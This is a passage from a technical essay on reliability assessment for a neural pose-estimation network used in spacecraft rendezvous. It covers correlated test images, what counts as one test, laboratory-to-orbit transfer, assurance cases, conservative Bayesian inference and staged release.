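The poses in Park and colleagues' photographs are random and independent, but every photograph shows the same mockup under one of ten lighting arrangements, with the lamp at constant intensity. The calculated limits therefore apply only to further photographs of this mockup under these lights. If the network's failures depend mainly on the type of foil, the 9,531 photographs count as one test because they all show the same mockup.

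Images from a single approach are even less independent, because each looks much like the one before. Suppose the errors in neighbouring images have a correlation ρ, and the correlation between images k steps apart is ρᵏ. For a long sequence, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average is about

n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

At one image every two seconds, a two-hour approach produces 3,600 images. With ρ = 0.99, they carry about as much information on the average error as 18 independent images, and with ρ = 0.9, about as much as 189. These correlations are illustrative, and the formula applies to averages. For rare failures, the number and length of separate runs of bad images matter more.

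Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several reasons software failures cluster. The inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, as when a turning solar panel reflects the Sun into the camera. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely, for example when a navigation filter has settled on a mirrored pose. Finally, conditions can become steadily harder, for instance as the target moves towards eclipse.

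They also find that a record without any failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A long run of successes can also occur because the tests stayed in the same easy conditions. An isolated failure followed by more successes would at least be evidence that failures don't persist.

### Counting whole approaches

A whole approach, from a new starting point to capture or retreat, is a better unit to count than a single image. Salako and Zhao, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), consider it reasonable to assume independence when the software acts only rarely and both it and its surroundings effectively reset in between. Two approaches with different starting points, Sun directions and spin rates come much closer to meeting these conditions than two images taken two seconds apart. For aviation,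 *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) similarly considers treating a complete flight as one test.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) use a smaller unit for self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They count each decision by a safety monitor to allow or stop a planned movement, rather than each camera or LiDAR sample. They acknowledge that successive decisions can affect one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

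The limit that successful tests place on the failure probability depends on what counts as one test. Park and D'Amico's navigation filter converged in all 1,000 repetitions of their 2022 test, which used only two image sequences. If the repetitions count as 1,000 independent tests, the failure probability is below 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is a fair limit for the random starting errors, but for new lighting and new paths the repetitions count as only two tests, and the limit rises to 78 per cent.

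Counting each approach as one test makes testing slower, though not impossible. A six-minute approach from 20 m to 2 m, repeated 2,995 times, would take about 300 hours of motion in a laboratory. With ten minutes to set up each approach, the tests would take 33 days of continuous work. Testing to a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would take nearly a year. If every approach used the same mockup, the result would still provide little evidence of performance on a satellite with different surfaces.

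### From a bad image to a failed mission

A wrong estimate causes a collision only if the filter accepts it, the controller acts on it and the abort logic doesn't stop the spacecraft in time. The flip rate per image therefore doesn't measure how often missions would fail.

At a flip rate of 0.1 per cent, about one approach in six contains at least one flip if each approach has 180 images and flips occur independently, but the filter should reject most isolated flips. If flips instead come in runs of 30 images, only about one approach in 167 contains a run. That run lasts a minute, during which a spacecraft moving at 5 cm/s travels 3 m. The second case is much more dangerous, although the flip rate per image is the same.

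To estimate the risk for a whole approach, engineers can multiply the probabilities along the chain. These numbers are illustrative:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| A run of bad estimates occurs | 5% |
| The filter accepts them | 10% |
| The alarm misses them | 20% |
| The resulting path leads to a collision | 50% |

The product is 0.05 per cent, or one collision in 2,000 approaches. Each probability has to apply to approaches in which the earlier steps have happened. An alarm that misses 20 per cent of all bad estimates may miss every one that the filter accepts, which would raise the risk to 1 in 400.

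The same problem has a long history in software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) questions the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Similarly, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) argues that a safety monitor can prevent car accidents but doesn't make it easier to prove that they won't happen, because how well the monitor works depends on the car. For a spacecraft, this means testing the network, filter, controller and alarm together.

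Testers also need to record the type of each failure, because an unnecessary retreat wastes fuel but a missed alarm can destroy the spacecraft. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that doesn't separate the two types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

Classifying a retreat can be difficult, because a safe outcome doesn't show that the retreat was necessary. For cars, researchers have reconstructed what would have happened without the intervention. In a closed-loop laboratory test, engineers could restart the approach from the moment of the alarm and let the simulated spacecraft continue. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation is.

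### From the laboratory to orbit

Even a perfect campaign measures the failure probability in the laboratory. The probability in orbit is limited by

P(failure in orbit) ≤ P(failure in the laboratory) + d

where d is the total-variation distance between the conditions in the laboratory and those in orbit. This is the same kind of limit as the one for conformal prediction, with a failure of the system as the event.

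Suppose laboratory tests show a failure probability below 0.1 per cent, and d is 5 per cent. The upper limit on the failure probability in orbit is then 5.1 per cent. Ten times as many laboratory tests would reduce that limit only to about 5.01 per cent. The team would gain far more by making the laboratory more like orbit.

But nobody knows d, because measuring it would require labelled real images, as it would for Chenni and colleagues' pose sets. The value of d also depends on what the team compares. If it compares complete images, d is probably near 1, which would make the limit useless. If it compares only whether the system failed, d is the difference in failure probability between the laboratory and orbit, which is what the team wanted to know.

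Flight images test the transfer directly, but there are very few of them. If a network had no failures on the 25 labelled flight images that Park and D'Amico used, its failure probability could still be as high as 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This bound assumes that the images are independent, although they come from a single mission. Showing a failure probability below 1 per cent would take 299 independent flight images without a failure. If whole flights are counted instead, one successful flight is consistent with a failure probability of up to 95 per cent. Seeker-1's few minutes of working vision are therefore valuable as a demonstration but provide almost no information about the failure rate.

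Laboratory results can still add to confidence in a system's performance in orbit if there is good reason to think orbit is no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyses this kind of reuse for self-driving cars that move to a new operating domain. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of scenarios in the old domain and 9 per cent in the new one. After 200 failure-free tests in the new domain, confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old domain raises it to 89.9 per cent, where it levels off.

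A rendezvous team would probably gain less, because the example depends on the new domain being easier. Park and colleagues removed some of the strongest glare from their test photographs, so a team would have to put such glare back into the tests before it could argue that orbit is no harder than the laboratory.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and lists what could make it wrong. Suppose the main claim is that the probability of an unsafe contact is below 1 in 1,000 per approach, as long as the spacecraft stays within its operational domain. The argument could look like this:

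| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network handles every listed combination of view and light | Rendered images and a search for failures | The renderer leaves out real glare |
| The complete system works with a real camera | Closed-loop approaches in a laboratory | One mockup and one set of lamps |
| The laboratory resembles orbit | Flight images, each recreated in the laboratory | Too few images, all from similar views |
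| The spacecraft retreats when estimates are bad | Long runs of deliberately mirrored poses | The same glare deceives network and alarm |
| The spacecraft stays in tested conditions | Independent range and Sun sensors | Nothing independent measures the target's orientation |

Rendered images cover a wide range of conditions, laboratory tests use real optics, and flight images test whether the laboratory is realistic. No single kind of test supports the main claim on its own. If the laboratory is not realistic, thousands of successful approaches to a target there lose much of their value as evidence.

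Similarly, according to Bishop and colleagues, the UK's nuclear regulator asks for two separate parts in a safety argument: evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and independent checks that include statistical testing.

An assurance case can also reduce the number of tests. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues use, starts from a limited statement of belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. It then assumes the worst distribution that fits this statement. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the failure probability it refers to and b the required limit, the confidence after n successful tests is at least

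θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the worst case, every good system is exactly at ε and every bad one is just above b, which makes them hardest to tell apart by testing. With an initial confidence of θ = 90 per cent, ε = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, it takes 830 successful approaches to reach 95 per cent confidence. If θ is 60 per cent instead, it takes 2,820.

The reduction is similar for cars. Bishop and colleagues report that, by the ordinary calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as the average American driver. If assessors are 90 per cent confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than that driver, the requirement falls to 69 million miles.

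Trust based on this calculation is then justified only if the initial confidence is. A team that raises θ from 60 to 90 per cent because its rendered images look convincing is omitting about 2,000 tests on the basis of an opinion. It should also avoid counting the same laboratory results both as a reason for the initial confidence and as tests.

The argument itself may also contain a mistake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly assessments made before operation can go wrong. Strigini (2025) shows in workshop slides how much such doubt matters. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷ is right, and a 10 per cent chance that the true value is 10⁻², the overall probability is about

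0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of the risk comes from the doubt, so improving the original claim to 10⁻⁸ would barely reduce it. Strigini suggests adding a weaker backup claim that holds even if the original is wrong.

Suppose the main claim about the network is that a rendezvous has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this claim is wrong, and the failure probability would then be 5 per cent, the overall risk is 0.59 per cent. A safe approach path that keeps the failure probability to 1 per cent even when the claim is wrong reduces the overall risk to 0.19 per cent.

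### Releasing the system in stages

A mission can leave some decisions about how far to trust a system until after launch. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggests that the initial evidence needs to cover only the first six months of a small fleet. Safe operation in those months is then evidence for the next period, when more aircraft are flying. Bishop and colleagues developed this idea into a method for calculating how much further operation a safe record justifies.

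A spacecraft could follow the same principle:

1. It stays at a safe distance and steers with other sensors. The network estimates the pose of the target but has no control over the thrusters.
2. The team compares these estimates with the rangefinder's distances and labels a sample of images by hand to check the orientation.
3. The network begins to guide small manoeuvres at this distance, on paths that miss the target even if the thrusters stop working.
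4. The spacecraft makes a series of closer approaches and retreats after each one. The team reviews every alarm and large disagreement before it allows the next step.
5. Capture follows only after enough successful approaches to the last safe stopping point.

The first two stages can reveal flips and constant errors on images of the real target, at little risk. They can't test how the network's errors affect the spacecraft's path, because the network isn't steering yet.

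Suppose the team is 90 per cent confident that the risk over the whole series of approaches is negligible, and assumes nothing about the risk if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, the first approach has a 10 per cent chance of failure. After ten safe approaches, the next has at most a 0.4 per cent chance of failure. After n safe approaches, the chance that the next n will all be safe is at least 97.4 per cent. The team could therefore double its total experience at each stage while keeping the risk in that stage below 3 per cent.

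This works only while the approaches remain comparable. Ten safe approaches to 10 m don't show that the spacecraft can safely come within 2 m, where the target fills more of the image and there is less room to stop. The team needs a new record at each distance. Changing the software also makes earlier approaches weaker evidence, which is a problem for a network that keeps learning in orbit.

Many missions also have fuel for only a few approaches. After five successes, the simple zero-failure rule still allows a failure probability as high as 45 per cent. Staged release on one spacecraft therefore mainly helps find serious mistakes early. Building a useful statistical record would take several missions with the same system and similar targets.

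### Statistics or safe trajectories?

Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, because it would take far too many tests. In civil aviation, the requirement for catastrophic failures corresponds to a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the zero-failure rule, proving this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Western regulators therefore check that developers followed good practice, rather than requiring statistical proof for software design faults.

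An uncrewed servicing mission can accept a much higher risk than aviation can, and running a few thousand laboratory approaches is expensive but possible. The argument against using test statistics to justify trust is therefore weaker here than in aviation. It is harder to show that the laboratory results also apply in orbit.

The alternative is to make safety depend as little as possible on the network. A spacecraft can follow a path that would carry it past the target if its thrusters stopped. It can also use a controller with built-in limits, and *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) mentions two kinds. Model predictive control plans ahead within explicit constraints. Artificial potential functions act like hills and valleys that push the spacecraft away from forbidden areas and draw it towards its goal, and they can provide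 safety guarantees. The spacecraft can also use run-time assurance, which checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety limit. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) cites earlier work on using run-time assurance for docking and inspection.

These methods can protect the spacecraft from network errors that no test revealed. But their guarantees hold only if the target's position is reliable, so a wrong estimate from the network can make both the guidance and its protection fail. A separate rangefinder helps, although it can't measure which way a long solar panel is pointing.

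Safe trajectories also can't cover the whole mission, because capture requires the spacecraft to follow a path that touches the target. A mission could sensibly rely on safe trajectories and independent sensors until the last safe stopping point, and concentrate statistical testing on what follows. If that point is 2 m from the target, the last stretch takes 40 seconds at 5 cm/s, and 2,995 tests of it would involve about 33 hours of motion instead of 300. Those tests would need new images, because SPEED+ has no views closer than about 2 m.
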